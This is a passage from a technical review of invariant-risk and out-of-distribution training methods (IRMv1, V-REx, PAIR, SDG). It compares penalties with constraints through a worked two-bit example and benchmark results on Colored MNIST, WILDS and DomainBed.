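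In the two-bit example with a held at 0.5, the average risk is a constant plus ½b² − 0.525b, and the variance of the risks is 0.005625b². Minimising the average risk plus λ times the variance gives

b = 0.525 / (1 + 0.01125·λ)

At λ = 1,000, b is still 0.043, and no finite λ makes it zero. At b = 0, the average risk has slope −0.525 and the variance has slope 0, so no multiplier on the variance can balance the two slopes.

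A level above zero does have a multiplier, but it grows as the level shrinks. Setting the variance equal to ε gives b = √ε/0.075, and the multiplier is then

μ = 3.5/√ε − 88.9

IRMv1 behaves the same way. When a and b are both free, its multiplier is about 5.25/√ε for small ε, and a weight of 1,000 leaves b at about 0.10.

The cure is to leave out the square. A limit of ε on the variance is the same requirement as a limit of s = √ε on the standard deviation, so the solution is the same. The multipliers are very different:

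| Limit on standard deviation | b | Multiplier on variance | Multiplier on standard deviation | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.133 | 261 | 5.2 | 0.464 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 3,411 | 6.8 | 0.383 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 34,911 | 6.98 | 0.376 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 7 | 0.375 |

A penalty of k times the standard deviation gives b = 0.525 − 0.075k until b reaches zero at k = 7, and b stays at zero for larger k. Optimisation researchers call this an *exact penalty* because a finite weight gives the constrained solution itself. MM-REx has this property with two environments because it penalises the absolute difference between their risks. Setting its minimum weight c_min to −3 corresponds to k = 7, where it drops X2 completely.

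One can also impose equal risks directly through the equation R₀.₂ − R₀.₁ = 0, with a multiplier that may take either sign. In this example the multiplier is 3.5, so the Lagrangian is 4 times the risk at β = 0.2 minus 3 times the risk at β = 0.1. This is the same extrapolation to β = 0.5 as in MM-REx with c_min = −3. The same approach works for IRM if the constraint sets the derivative itself, rather than its square, to zero in each environment. The multipliers are then −5.25 at β = 0.1 and 5.25 at β = 0.2, and the Lagrangian's only minimum is at the predictor that uses X1 alone.

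Descent-ascent does not solve the problem for a squared term with a level of exactly zero. The term is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise. As b shrinks, the variance shrinks in proportion to b², so the multiplier rises more and more slowly. If b settles after each multiplier update, it is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of updates, so halving b takes about eight times as many updates.

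In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) train a model to judge whether a document supports a claim. One constraint keeps the model's predictions the same when the claim is paraphrased, and another keeps the prediction for the paraphrased claim close to the correct label. Descent-ascent gave an average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 79.73 over 11 tasks, compared with 77.29 for fixed weights on the same two terms. But they set every tolerance to zero, and neither term can be negative, so the multipliers could only rise. The experiment therefore compares fixed weights with rising ones, and does not test whether aiming for a particular constraint level helps.

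At λ = 1,000, the leftover weight on X2 gives V-REx a risk of 0.402 at β = 0.9, compared with 0.375 for a predictor that uses X1 alone, but the two predict the same labels. Optimisation may be the larger problem. At λ = 1,000,000, the objective curves about 11,000 times more sharply in b than the average risk does, so gradient descent has to take tiny steps.

### Predicting which penalties eliminate a shortcut

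In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui explain more generally which penalties eliminate a spurious feature and which only shrink it. They use Landau theory, which describes how a metal becomes magnetic as it cools. The training objective corresponds to the energy, the size of a learned feature to the magnetisation, and the penalty weight to the temperature. When a feature's weight is close to zero, the terms in the objective with the lowest powers of that weight determine whether it grows or shrinks to zero.

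Their basic model has one feature, whose weight in the prediction is a product b = u·v, as in a two-layer network. Apart from a constant, the objective is

−S·uv + ½(m + λ₄γ)·u²v² + ½(κ + λ₂γ)·u² + ½κ·v²

S measures how well the feature predicts the label in training, m is the curvature of the loss, and κ is the strength of *weight decay*, a standard penalty on large parameters. γ measures how much the feature varies between environments. Two penalties act on that variation. One is λ₂ times a term of total degree two in u and v, and the other is λ₄ times a term of total degree four.

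Suppose S is positive. At a minimum with b above zero, the two derivatives give

(κ + λ₂γ)·u = v·(S − (m + λ₄γ)·b) and κ·v = u·(S − (m + λ₄γ)·b)

Multiplying these equations together and cancelling uv leads to the main formula:

b = max(0, S − √(κ(κ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Raising λ₂ reduces the numerator, which reaches zero when λ₂ = (S²/κ − κ)/γ, whereas raising λ₄ increases only the denominator, so b shrinks but never reaches zero. With S = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and κ = 0.2, the feature has a weight of 0.133 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty reduces this weight to zero at λ₂ = 1.05. A quartic penalty of the same strength reduces it to 0.091, and one of strength 100 reduces it to 0.003.

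The V-REx result above is a special case of the formula. The variance is proportional to b², or u²v², so it counts as quartic in u and v. This assumes that the risks are equal before the model uses the feature, as they are here. Setting S = 0.525, m = 1, λ₄γ = 0.01125·λ and weight decay to zero recovers the earlier expression for b.

In the theory, IRMv1 also belongs to the quartic group, but it has higher-order terms of both signs, so the spurious weight can fall suddenly at large λ. The theory predicts that under group DRO the spurious weight falls and then levels off. Penalties that match the average features of different environments are quadratic and should eliminate a shortcut at a finite penalty weight.

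In single-feature models, the team measured how predictive a shortcut had to be before each method began to learn it, and the results matched the theory to within 0.000005. They then trained networks with one to three hidden layers on data with one stable feature, one shortcut and some noise. The overall patterns held. Matching averages removed the shortcut at a finite penalty weight, V-REx shrank it gradually and group DRO levelled off. The weights at which these effects appeared varied with the network, and the curves at large weights often deviated from the simple theory.

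A quadratic penalty is not always the better choice. In the two-bit example, X2 averages zero in every environment, so a penalty on differences in average features would have no effect on it. Such a penalty can also weaken the stable feature, because that feature's average differs slightly between environments by chance. At a penalty weight of 100, this chance variation added 2.86 to the pressure against the stable feature with 256 examples per environment and 0.05 with 8,192, compared with 0.2 from weight decay. Training also slows sharply near the threshold, because the competing forces on the feature nearly cancel.

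The formula is exact only for this model with squared loss. For other losses and networks, it describes behaviour near the point where a feature appears. It also assumes γ is known, and Wang, He and Cui note that a finite set of training environments cannot determine the true sensitivities without further assumptions. So the theory can help choose the form of a penalty, but it does not identify the spurious feature.

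### Is an OOD term a requirement at all?

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements, such as a memory budget or a fairness limit. They accept that a penalty may suit a proxy with no clear threshold. An OOD term is such a proxy, so their complaint that a penalty lets developers quietly relax a requirement hardly applies to it. The case for a constraint then depends on whether ε is easier to choose than λ.

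A constraint level is sometimes easier to choose than a penalty weight. In the two-bit example, the extra risk at β = 0.9 is at most 15 times the limit ε on the standard deviation, so someone who can tolerate an extra risk of 0.15 can set ε to 0.01 in advance. They could find the matching weight, 261, only by solving the problem. But calculating the factor of 15 requires knowing the test environment. Without that knowledge, ε is one more setting to tune on held-out environments.

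A constraint level chosen for one set of environments can't safely be reused for another. If the training environments had β = 0.14 and 0.16, a level of 0.01 would barely change the ERM solution. A penalty weight of 261 would also fail, leaving b at about 0.47 with a held at 0.5.

A more technical objection is that training normally estimates g from a small batch of examples, so the estimate is noisy. Ramirez and colleagues warn that the multiplier then fluctuates instead of settling. The estimate of the V-REx term is also too high on average, because sampling error makes equal risks look different.

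This bias can be large. For the predictor that uses X1 alone, with batches of 256 examples from each environment, the true variance of the risks is zero, but the average estimate is 0.00037, nearly four times a constraint level of 0.0001. The multiplier keeps rising until training reduces the estimate by making the loss vary less from one example to the next. With b at zero, this requires lowering a from 0.5 to about 0.26, which raises the risk from 0.375 to about 0.40 in every environment. Lowering a further leads to the zero predictor, whose loss is exactly 0.5 on every example. Noise in the estimate may be one reason strong penalties push networks towards constant predictions.

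The squared terms in IRM and V-REx are easy to estimate without bias. For V-REx, we can estimate the difference in risks on two independent batches and multiply the results, as the IRM paper does for its own penalty. This doesn't work for the absolute difference, which isn't a product. With the same batches, the estimates of two equal risks differ by 0.03 on average. The absolute difference can eliminate a feature, which the squared terms cannot, but it needs much larger batches.

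The last objection is that a constraint can hold in training and fail on new data. A network that has memorised its training examples meets the V-REx bound automatically, so the multiplier drops back towards zero. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same problem. Updating the multiplier on held-out examples from the training environments would at least reveal the violation.

### What theory guarantees

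Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, set out what it means to learn under constraints from a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model must have an average loss within τ of the best constrained solution, and it must exceed each constraint by at most τ. They prove that any class of models that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them. The number of examples needed from each distribution is proportional to

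(d + log(1/δ)) / τ²

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns the class can fit. Ordinary learning needs the same order of examples, so in this sense constraints cost nothing extra.

The 2020 theorem says that minimising the average loss subject to constraints measured on the sample is enough. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, a later paper by the same authors and two colleagues, gives an example in which that procedure almost always fails. Two candidate models, with losses of 1/16 and 1/8, both satisfy the true constraints, but the better one satisfies them with no margin. Chance variation in the sample makes it violate one constraint or the other, so the procedure picks the worse model, however large the sample. Loosening the constraints slightly would allow the better model. The same weakness appears when sampling error leaves the exact IRM constraint with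 no useful solution.

Both papers therefore turn to the dual problem, in which the multipliers are variables too. The later paper proves that, with high probability,

|P* − D*| ≤ (1 + Δ)·(M·ν + ζ)

P* is the loss of the best constrained model, and D* is the value of the dual problem computed from the sample. Δ is the size of the multipliers, M limits how fast the losses change with the prediction, ν is small if the model class is flexible, and ζ is the sampling error, which typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At least one model that solves the dual exceeds each constraint by no more than that constraint's sampling error. For classification, the losses need not be convex if no single input has positive probability given its label. Images roughly meet this condition, but the two-bit example does not.

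The theorem covers constraints on expected losses, but the V-REx and IRMv1 terms are squares of expectations, so they do not fit it directly. The theorem also requires a model that satisfies every constraint with a margin. No model can do this when the constraint level is zero, because a square is never negative. A positive limit on the difference between two risks, in either direction, fits more naturally. Each direction constrains an expectation over labelled examples from two known environments, and a predictor with equal risks satisfies both constraints with a margin.

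Other solutions of the dual may violate the constraints, which limits the theorem's practical use. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a classifier under several fairness constraints. After its accuracy had settled, it violated at least one constraint in 85% of the remaining iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would usually have produced an unacceptable model. To avoid this problem, earlier guarantees relied on storing the model from every iteration and choosing one at random for each use, which is impractical for large networks.

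Elenter and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model doesn't need this. At the optimal multipliers, the constraint values of every model that minimises the Lagrangian are close to those of the ideal solution. The squared distance is at most

2·B·M·ν·(1 + ‖μ‖)·(1 + √(B/A))²

where ‖μ‖ is the total size of the multipliers, and A and B are the smallest and largest curvature of the ideal dual problem near its solution. The proof needs losses that are convex in the prediction. It also needs constraints whose gradients at the solution are *linearly independent*, meaning that no combination of them cancels out. A squared term at level zero fails this condition because its gradient there is zero. At small positive levels its multiplier runs into the thousands, and a bound that grows with ‖μ‖ would be nearly useless. In the two-bit example, a limit on the standard deviation keeps the multiplier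 at 7 or below for the same set of allowed predictors.

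## Imposing both constraints at once

The scalar IRM constraint and the V-REx constraint each accept some predictors that the other rejects. When α = 0.1, for example, the V-REx constraint excludes the spurious solution that the scalar IRM constraint accepts. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore use both. Their method, PAIR, treats the average risk, the IRMv1 term and the V-REx term as three objectives. With bounds on the last two, the problem is

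minimise over f: R̄(f), subject to g_IRM(f) ≤ ε_IRM and g_VREx(f) ≤ ε_VREx

Here g_IRM and g_VREx are the IRMv1 and V-REx terms. Chen and colleagues use small positive levels instead of zero because noise can make the exact constraints impossible to satisfy.

### Why the invariant predictor is missing from the Pareto front

One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is *Pareto optimal*, and the objective values of all such models form the *Pareto front*. Along the front, improving one objective worsens at least one other. A method that looks for the best trade-off between its objectives will not choose a dominated model, so it can choose the desired predictor only if that predictor is Pareto optimal for those objectives.

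In the two-bit example with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.11 and 0.4, the average risk and the IRMv1 term fail to do this:

| Predictor | Average risk | IRMv1 term | V-REx term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.162 | 0.00008 | 0.0007 |
| Spurious IRM solution | 0.169 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| X1 alone | 0.180 | 0 | 0 |

The spurious solution dominates the solution using X1 alone on the first two objectives, because both solutions have an IRMv1 term of zero and the spurious one has lower average risk. Adjusting the penalty weight or improving the optimiser cannot change this.

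Treating the two training risks as separate objectives doesn't help either, because the group DRO predictor, with a ≈ 0.788 and b ≈ 0.074, has risks of 0.162 and 0.177, both below the 0.18 of X1 alone. X1 alone does, however, minimise 1.34 times the risk at β = 0.4 minus 0.34 times the risk at β = 0.11, which equals the risk at β = 0.5. Chen and colleagues chose V-REx as the third objective because it derives from weighted sums like this one, in which some weights are negative.

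Adding the V-REx term puts the predictor that uses only X1 on the Pareto front, because no predictor has a lower average risk with both OOD terms at zero. The bounds still have to be tight. In this example, the ERM predictor satisfies ε_IRM = 0.0001 and ε_VREx = 0.001, so constraints at those levels would have no effect.

### Which predictors satisfy both constraints

For squared loss and any two different values of β, the earlier derivations give

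- scalar IRM condition: b(2ap − 1) = 0, so b = 0 or a = 1/(2p)
- equal risks: b(1 − ap) = 0, so b = 0 or a = 1/p

If b were not zero, a would have to equal both 1/(2p) and 1/p, which is impossible. So b = 0, and the rest of the IRM condition, a² = ap, gives either a = 0, the zero predictor, or a = p, the predictor that uses only X1. The predictor that uses only X1 has the lower risk. Chen and colleagues prove this for every α, and also for logistic loss.

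Their proof covers only predictors whose output changes sign when both bits do. Without that restriction, other predictors also satisfy both conditions, such as c + aX1 with a² + c² = ap. These have an average risk of ½(1 − ap), which is lowest when a = p and c = 0, so the solution still uses only X1.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone would have been enough here. Their proof therefore shows that adding V-REx corrects a fault in IRMv1, but it does not show that adding IRMv1 improves on V-REx alone.

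Combining the constraints can also leave no solution at all. Take the earlier example in which Y = X1 + N_Y and X2 = Y + N_2, with label noise of variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The mean squared error of a linear predictor uX1 + vX2 is

(u + v − 1)² + (v − 1)²·Var(N_Y) + v²

The risks are equal only if v = 1. The scalar IRM condition then becomes u² + u + 1 = 0, which has no real solution, so no linear predictor satisfies both constraints. Even the zero predictor fails, because the labels vary more in one environment than in the other. If the IRM constraint stays exact, the predictor that uses only X1 becomes feasible, and is the solution, once ε_VREx reaches the variance of its two risks, 0.25. Without already knowing how noisy the labels were, a practitioner would have no reason to choose that value.

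Chen and colleagues give conditions that rule this case out. For squared loss, every invariant predictor also has equal risks if the average squared label and the distribution of the extracted features are the same in all environments. The two-bit example meets both conditions.

### Whether the IRM term adds anything

Chen and colleagues keep the IRMv1 term because, in practice, V-REx loses test accuracy more sharply than IRMv1 as the training environments become more similar. They found this by training networks on Colored MNIST with one environment at β = 0.1 and moving the other environment's β closer to that value. They attribute the difference to the gradient of the variance, which vanishes as the environments become alike, while the IRMv1 gradient remains. Noise in small batches then makes the weak variance signal even harder to follow.

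The two-bit example does not fully support this explanation. With α = 0.25, moving the training environments from β = 0.1 and 0.2 to β = 0.14 and 0.16 shrinks the difference between them fivefold. For the ERM predictor, this divides both the V-REx term and the IRMv1 term by 25. When the environments are identical, the IRMv1 term penalises a predictor only if rescaling all its predictions would reduce the risk, and rescaling the ERM predictor's would not. IRMv1's advantage in the experiment therefore probably comes from noisy estimates or from the way networks train. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) likewise notes that IRM depends on spurious correlations varying across the training environments.

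The IRMv1 term can also do harm. Chen and colleagues trained a network on grey images so that it used only the digit's shape, then continued training it with each method. On one version of Colored MNIST, the network still relied on shape alone under V-REx and PAIR, but not under IRMv1 or a fixed-weight sum of the IRMv1 and V-REx terms.

A regression task gives the combination more support. The label is sin(X1) + 1, so it does not depend on X2, but the two training environments cover different regions of X1 and X2. Both environments include values of X1 between −2 and 2, so predictions in that range should not change with X2. When the training inputs came from normal distributions, predictions did change with X2 under IRMv1, V-REx and their fixed-weight sum, but hardly at all under PAIR. However, the labels contain no noise, so the true function has zero risk in both environments and minimises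 all three objectives at once. The task therefore tests which of many good fits training finds rather than how well a method handles a trade-off. Since PAIR and the fixed-weight sum have the same objectives, the difference between their results comes from the optimiser.

### How the optimiser works

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists poor optimisation of the non-convex constrained problem and too few environments among the reasons invariance methods fail. A third objective makes the optimisation harder because it adds another weight to tune. Chen and colleagues also expect it to make the Pareto front more complicated, so that the desired predictor is more likely to lie on a non-convex part that no fixed weights can reach.

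PAIR's optimiser has two phases. It first trains the model with ERM alone, to bring it close to the front. It then balances the objectives according to a *preference vector*, which contains one number p_i for each objective L_i. The target is a Pareto optimal model for which all the products p_i·L_i are equal. Each balancing step, adapted from an existing multi-objective solver, works as follows:

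1. Compute the three objectives and their gradients on batches from several training environments.
2. Convert the products into shares, u_i = p_i·L_i / Σ p_j·L_j. At the target, each share is one third.
3. Measure the distance from the target as μ = Σ u_i·log(3u_i), which is zero only when the shares are equal.
4. Compute p_i·(log(3u_i) − μ) for each objective. A positive value means that the objective should fall, and a negative value means that it may rise.
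5. Find non-negative weights, adding up to 1, whose combined gradient best matches those changes. The resulting step must not raise the objective with the largest share.
6. Update the model with the weighted gradient.

Descent-ascent builds up a multiplier over many steps, whereas PAIR recalculates its weights from the current losses each time.

The usual preference vector is (1, 10¹⁰, 10¹²) for average risk, IRMv1 and V-REx. Ideally, each preference is the reciprocal of the value its objective should reach, so choosing the vector amounts to setting constraint levels. With this vector, the IRMv1 term should be 10¹⁰ times smaller than the average risk and the V-REx term 10¹² times smaller. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit example with α = 0.25, multiplying each objective by its preference gives about 0.2, 18 million and 2.6 billion. The V-REx product is the largest, so the first balancing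 step must not raise the V-REx term.

Real training cannot reach such targets. At an average risk of 0.375, the variance of the risks would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹³, but with batches of 256, sampling error alone makes the estimated variance about 0.0004. The vector therefore effectively makes the optimiser keep reducing the OOD terms for as long as it can. This may be why Chen and colleagues found high accuracy on Colored MNIST across a range of preferences.

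They also prove that PAIR finds an approximate solution if the number of examples is at least

(32·L²·p²/δ²) · log(2K·H/γ)

Here L is the largest possible loss, p the largest preference, K the number of objectives, H the number of candidate models and γ the allowed probability of failure. The quantity δ is the smallest gap, over all candidates, between the tolerance and the difference of two products. If the two products are equal for any candidate, δ is at most the tolerance. With L and the tolerance equal to 1 and a preference of 10¹², the formula requires more than 3 × 10²⁵ examples, so it gives no guarantee for training with the usual vector.

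Two practical changes move the method further from the theory. The solver accepts only non-negative losses, but the unbiased two-batch estimate of the IRMv1 term can be negative, so Chen and colleagues multiply negative estimates by a negative constant. This makes the estimate too high on average. To save memory, they also calculate the weights from the gradients of the last layer only. This did not lower test accuracy on Colored MNIST, which was 69.2%, compared with 68.6% for gradients from the whole network.

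### Accuracy on Colored MNIST

Chen and colleagues tested PAIR on the original Colored MNIST and on the modified version from Kamath and colleagues, with α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and 0.25. These are the accuracies with the colours reversed:

| Method | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1% | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| IRMv1 and V-REx, fixed weight | 65.8% | 81.6% |
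| PAIR | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| ERM on grey images | 72.2% | 86.5% |

PAIR clearly beats IRMv1 on the modified task, but it beats V-REx by only 0.6 and 0.8 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. When the team repeated the experiment on different hardware, the margins were 0.3 points on both tasks. Adding the IRMv1 term at a fixed weight made V-REx worse, and the adaptive weights recovered little more than that loss. All the methods also benefited from validation data from the test environment.

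In the two-bit version of the modified task, ERM and the spurious IRM solution predict the same labels as X1 alone, so the task does not directly test the spurious solution. The differences in the right-hand column must come from how networks learn shape and colour from images, and colour is much easier to learn.

To check whether fixed weights only needed better tuning, the team tried 294 combinations of seven values for each penalty weight and six lengths of ERM training. They later extended the weights up to 10¹². For each length of ERM training, the best fixed-weight result was no better than PAIR. The gap was small on two WILDS datasets, where they tried nine pairs of weights. The best fixed weights reached 74.3% on online comments and 34.4% on satellite images, compared with 75.2% and 35.5% for PAIR.

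Research on multi-task learning, where one network minimises several losses, also gives reason to doubt that adaptive weights find models that fixed weights cannot. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that well-chosen fixed weights matched adaptive methods on language and vision tasks, and warned that many comparisons use poorly tuned baselines. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) acknowledged that fixed weights miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front but did not find this to be a problem in practice.

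In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), networks trained with fixed weights copied from an adaptive optimiser were competitive, though sometimes less stable. The adaptive weights had settled to constant values late in training. The main benefit of adaptive weights may be a shorter search, since finding good fixed weights takes several training runs, as *AutoScale* (2025) points out. OOD terms may be a harder case than ordinary tasks, because a squared term needs a larger and larger weight as it shrinks.

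Adding more constraints does not reliably help. Chen and colleagues also combined IRMv1 and V-REx with two further OOD terms, one that limits feature variance and one that matches gradient variance across environments. With a fixed weight, accuracy on the original Colored MNIST fell to 50%, the same as guessing. PAIR reached 66.9% with all four terms, still below V-REx alone.

### Results on WILDS

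The results on six WILDS datasets are more informative because the shifts are real. Higher is better in every row except the last, which gives the average rank among nine methods:

| Dataset and measure | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tissue slides: accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, online comments: worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
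| FMoW, satellite images: worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.0 | 27.2 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs: F1 score | 30.8 | 15.1 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| PovertyMap, wealth from satellite images: worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| RxRx1, cell images: accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| Average rank | 4.50 | 7.67 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 2.17 |

PAIR has the best average rank, ahead of a data-augmentation method at 2.67. It also does better than IRMv1 and V-REx on every dataset, which we would not have expected from the Colored MNIST results. But ranks don't show how large the differences are. The gain over ERM is 19 points on online comments but under 4 points on tissue slides, where results vary by about 7 points between runs. The fixed-weight combination already achieves most of the gain on online comments.

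PAIR does worse than ERM on the wildlife photographs and the cell images. On both, Chen and colleagues froze the feature extractor after the ERM phase because of memory limits, so the balancing phase could change only how the model used the features ERM had already learned. This may explain why PAIR stayed close to ERM on the cell images while IRMv1 and V-REx fell to about 8%.

The preference vector also needed some tuning. The team changed the IRMv1 preference on five of the six datasets, setting it to 10¹² for tissue slides and land-use images and to 10⁸ for online comments, wealth and cell images. PAIR replaces two penalty weights with two relative preferences, which seem easier to set, but someone still has to choose them without data from the test environment.

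### Choosing among trained models

Even a good optimiser produces many candidate models, and validation accuracy on the training environments favours those that rely on spurious features. Chen and colleagues therefore use the OOD terms in model selection as well as in training. They score each saved model by summing its objectives, weighted by a normalised preference vector. They set the preferences from the losses seen in earlier runs, with extra weight on the OOD terms.

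From each run, the rule picks the saved model with the best score, ignoring the early part of the run, when the model has not converged. It then drops runs whose validation accuracy is in the lower half of the observed range and picks the model with the best score from the rest. The published pseudo-code takes the highest score, which fits the stated aim only if the losses are negated.

On DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST, this changed the results for IRMv1 considerably. Each environment takes a turn as the unseen one:

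| Unseen environment | Choice by validation accuracy | Choice with the PAIR rule |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1 | 72.3% | 67.4% |
| β = 0.2 | 72.6% | 64.8% |
| β = 0.9 | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Average | 51.6% | 52.2% |

The rule raises the worst accuracy by 14.3 points, to 24.2%, and lowers the other two by 4.9 and 7.8 points. The worst accuracy is still far below that of guessing, so the chosen model still relies on colour. On PACS, IRMv1's accuracy on its worst image style rose from 73.1% to 80.4%, and its average rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. On wildlife photographs from four camera locations, the worst accuracy rose from 35.6% to 37.0%, but the average fell from 44.9% to 41.1%.

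When validation data from the test environment were available, the rule could lower even the worst accuracy. On Colored MNIST at β = 0.9, Group DRO's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.8%. The OOD terms are a reasonable guide when nothing better is available, but a small sample from the environment where the model will operate is more useful.

### Calibration and later work

In *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, Yoshida and Naganuma (2024) tested PAIR independently of its developers. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. An invariant predictor should be equally overconfident in every environment, so they measured how much the calibration error varied between environments, including the test environment.

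On Colored MNIST, PAIR and IRMv1 had similar calibration errors in training and test, while ERM was much more overconfident in the test environment. The results were mixed on three datasets where the environments differ mainly in how the images look:

| Dataset | Variance of calibration error: ERM / IRMv1 / PAIR | Variance of log loss: ERM / IRMv1 / PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 2.21 / 3.61 / 11.17 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.05 |
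| PACS | 19.86 / 23.62 / 6.19 | 0.15 / 0.12 / 0.05 |
| VLCS | 17.97 / 65.99 / 33.50 | 0.12 / 0.32 / 0.19 |

PAIR had the lowest variance of the six methods tested on PACS and the highest on rotated digits. The right-hand column is especially relevant because the V-REx term limits the variance of the loss across the training environments. PACS was the only dataset on which PAIR's losses varied less than ERM's when the test environment was included. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training early to give the methods similar test accuracies, so the results can't be used to rank the methods by accuracy. Each result comes from only three runs, which varied widely on PACS and VLCS.

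*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) applies the Pareto idea to gradients instead of losses. It averages the updates from training on each environment separately, then adds a correction in the direction of a weighted sum of those updates. Environments whose updates conflict with the average get more weight. The method needs no IRM or V-REx term, but the size of the correction is still a hyperparameter.

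## Minimising the out-of-distribution term among models with the lowest average loss

Bounding an OOD term usually raises the average risk. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, swap the objective and the constraint so that the average risk stays at its minimum:

minimise over θ: g(θ), subject to: θ minimises R̄

The OOD term g then affects only the choice among models that tie for the lowest average risk. *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (2024) calls problems of this kind *lexicographic optimisation*. Another example is using a validation loss to choose among models that all minimise the training loss.

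The penalised objective R̄ + λ·g links this problem to the earlier ones. Under mild conditions, its solutions approach the models with the smallest OOD term as λ grows, and the solutions of the reversed problem as λ shrinks towards zero. Training with a tiny λ would be a poor way to find the reversed problem's solutions, because the OOD term would barely affect each training step.

### The argument for putting average loss first

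For any model,

risk in an unseen environment = average training risk + gap

where the gap is simply the difference between the two risks. An OOD term is useful if it shrinks the gap by more than it raises the average risk. In the two-bit example it does: moving from the ERM predictor to X1 alone adds 0.157 to the average risk but removes a gap of 0.767 at β = 0.9. Sener and Koltun suspect that on real benchmarks the average risk often rises by more than the gap shrinks, either because the penalty is inaccurate or because the two terms are hard to optimise together.

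Their evidence comes from the WILDS results of Koh and colleagues for CORAL, a method that penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of a network's last-layer features. CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine datasets, but ERM scored higher out of distribution on seven of nine.

A small gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores can also mean that a model does badly on both. On the molecule dataset, CORAL's gap was 0.5 points and ERM's was 0.6, but CORAL scored more than nine points lower both in and out of distribution. Excess average loss could explain ERM's lead on five of the seven datasets where ERM came out ahead, but not on the other two. On tissue slides, CORAL scored 95.4% in distribution and ERM 93.2%, but CORAL scored 59.5% at the new hospital and ERM 70.3%. On wealth prediction, CORAL also did better in distribution and worse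 out of distribution, by smaller margins.

### How the algorithm works

Nobody can check that a neural network has reached the lowest possible average risk, because the risk is not convex in the weights. Sener and Koltun therefore require only a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the average risk is zero. They prove that gradient descent still approaches such a point when its updates are slightly wrong, provided that the errors shrink. At step t, the expected update may differ from the ERM gradient by at most D/√t, for some constant D. With a suitable step size, the average squared gradient over T steps is then at most

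2·(√(Δ·μ·V) + L·D) / √T

Here Δ bounds the risk, L limits how fast the risk can change, μ limits how fast its gradient can change, and V bounds the expected squared size of an update. The permitted errors contribute only the L·D part, so the bound still falls to zero as training continues.

Within this allowance, the algorithm looks for the update that lowers the OOD term most. Its updates can differ a lot from ERM's early in training but must nearly match them by the end. Sener and Koltun call the method *satisficing domain generalization* (SDG), after Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. The ERM update is always within the allowance, so the best permitted update gives an OOD term at least as low as an ERM update from the same point would. This does not prove that the finished model has a lower OOD term than one trained with ERM throughout.

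Sener and Koltun choose the update with a method from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a file can be compressed if the decoded copy may differ from the original by a limited amount. The OOD term replaces the compressed file's size, and the deviation from the ERM gradient replaces the copying error. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm solves the compression problem by repeatedly adjusting probabilities. Sener and Koltun's version also discourages updates that carry information about their source environment.

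Searching over all possible updates would be impossible for a large network, so they treat each parameter separately and decide only whether to follow the ERM gradient or reverse it:

1. Give both directions a probability of one half.
2. For each environment, multiply each direction's probability by exp(−cost/γ). The cost is the direction's effect on the OOD term plus β̃ times its distance from that environment's own gradient. Rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1.
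3. Average the probabilities over the environments and return to step 2, for 25 rounds in total.
4. Draw a direction at random using the final probabilities, and update the parameter.

The weight β̃ (unrelated to the flip probability β) grows with the square root of the number of epochs, so departures from the environments' gradients are penalised more heavily as training proceeds. The scale γ is a running average of the costs. The practical algorithm does not check whether an update stays within D/√t. It relies on the growth of β̃, whose final value is chosen from 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

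Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.3 in the original two-bit example. An ERM step would raise b, which would also raise the V-REx term. SDG might lower b early in training, but it has to follow ERM and raise b again as the allowance shrinks.

### Results on WILDS and DomainBed

Sener and Koltun applied SDG to CORAL on seven WILDS datasets. Each cell gives the score for CORAL, then CORAL with SDG, then ERM:

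| Dataset | Out of distribution | In distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 32.8 / 34.6 / 31.0 | 43.5 / 48.1 / 47.0 |
| Tissue slides | 59.5 / 75.2 / 70.3 | 95.4 / 95.5 / 93.2 |
| Molecules | 17.9 / 25.8 / 27.2 | 18.4 / 28.3 / 27.8 |
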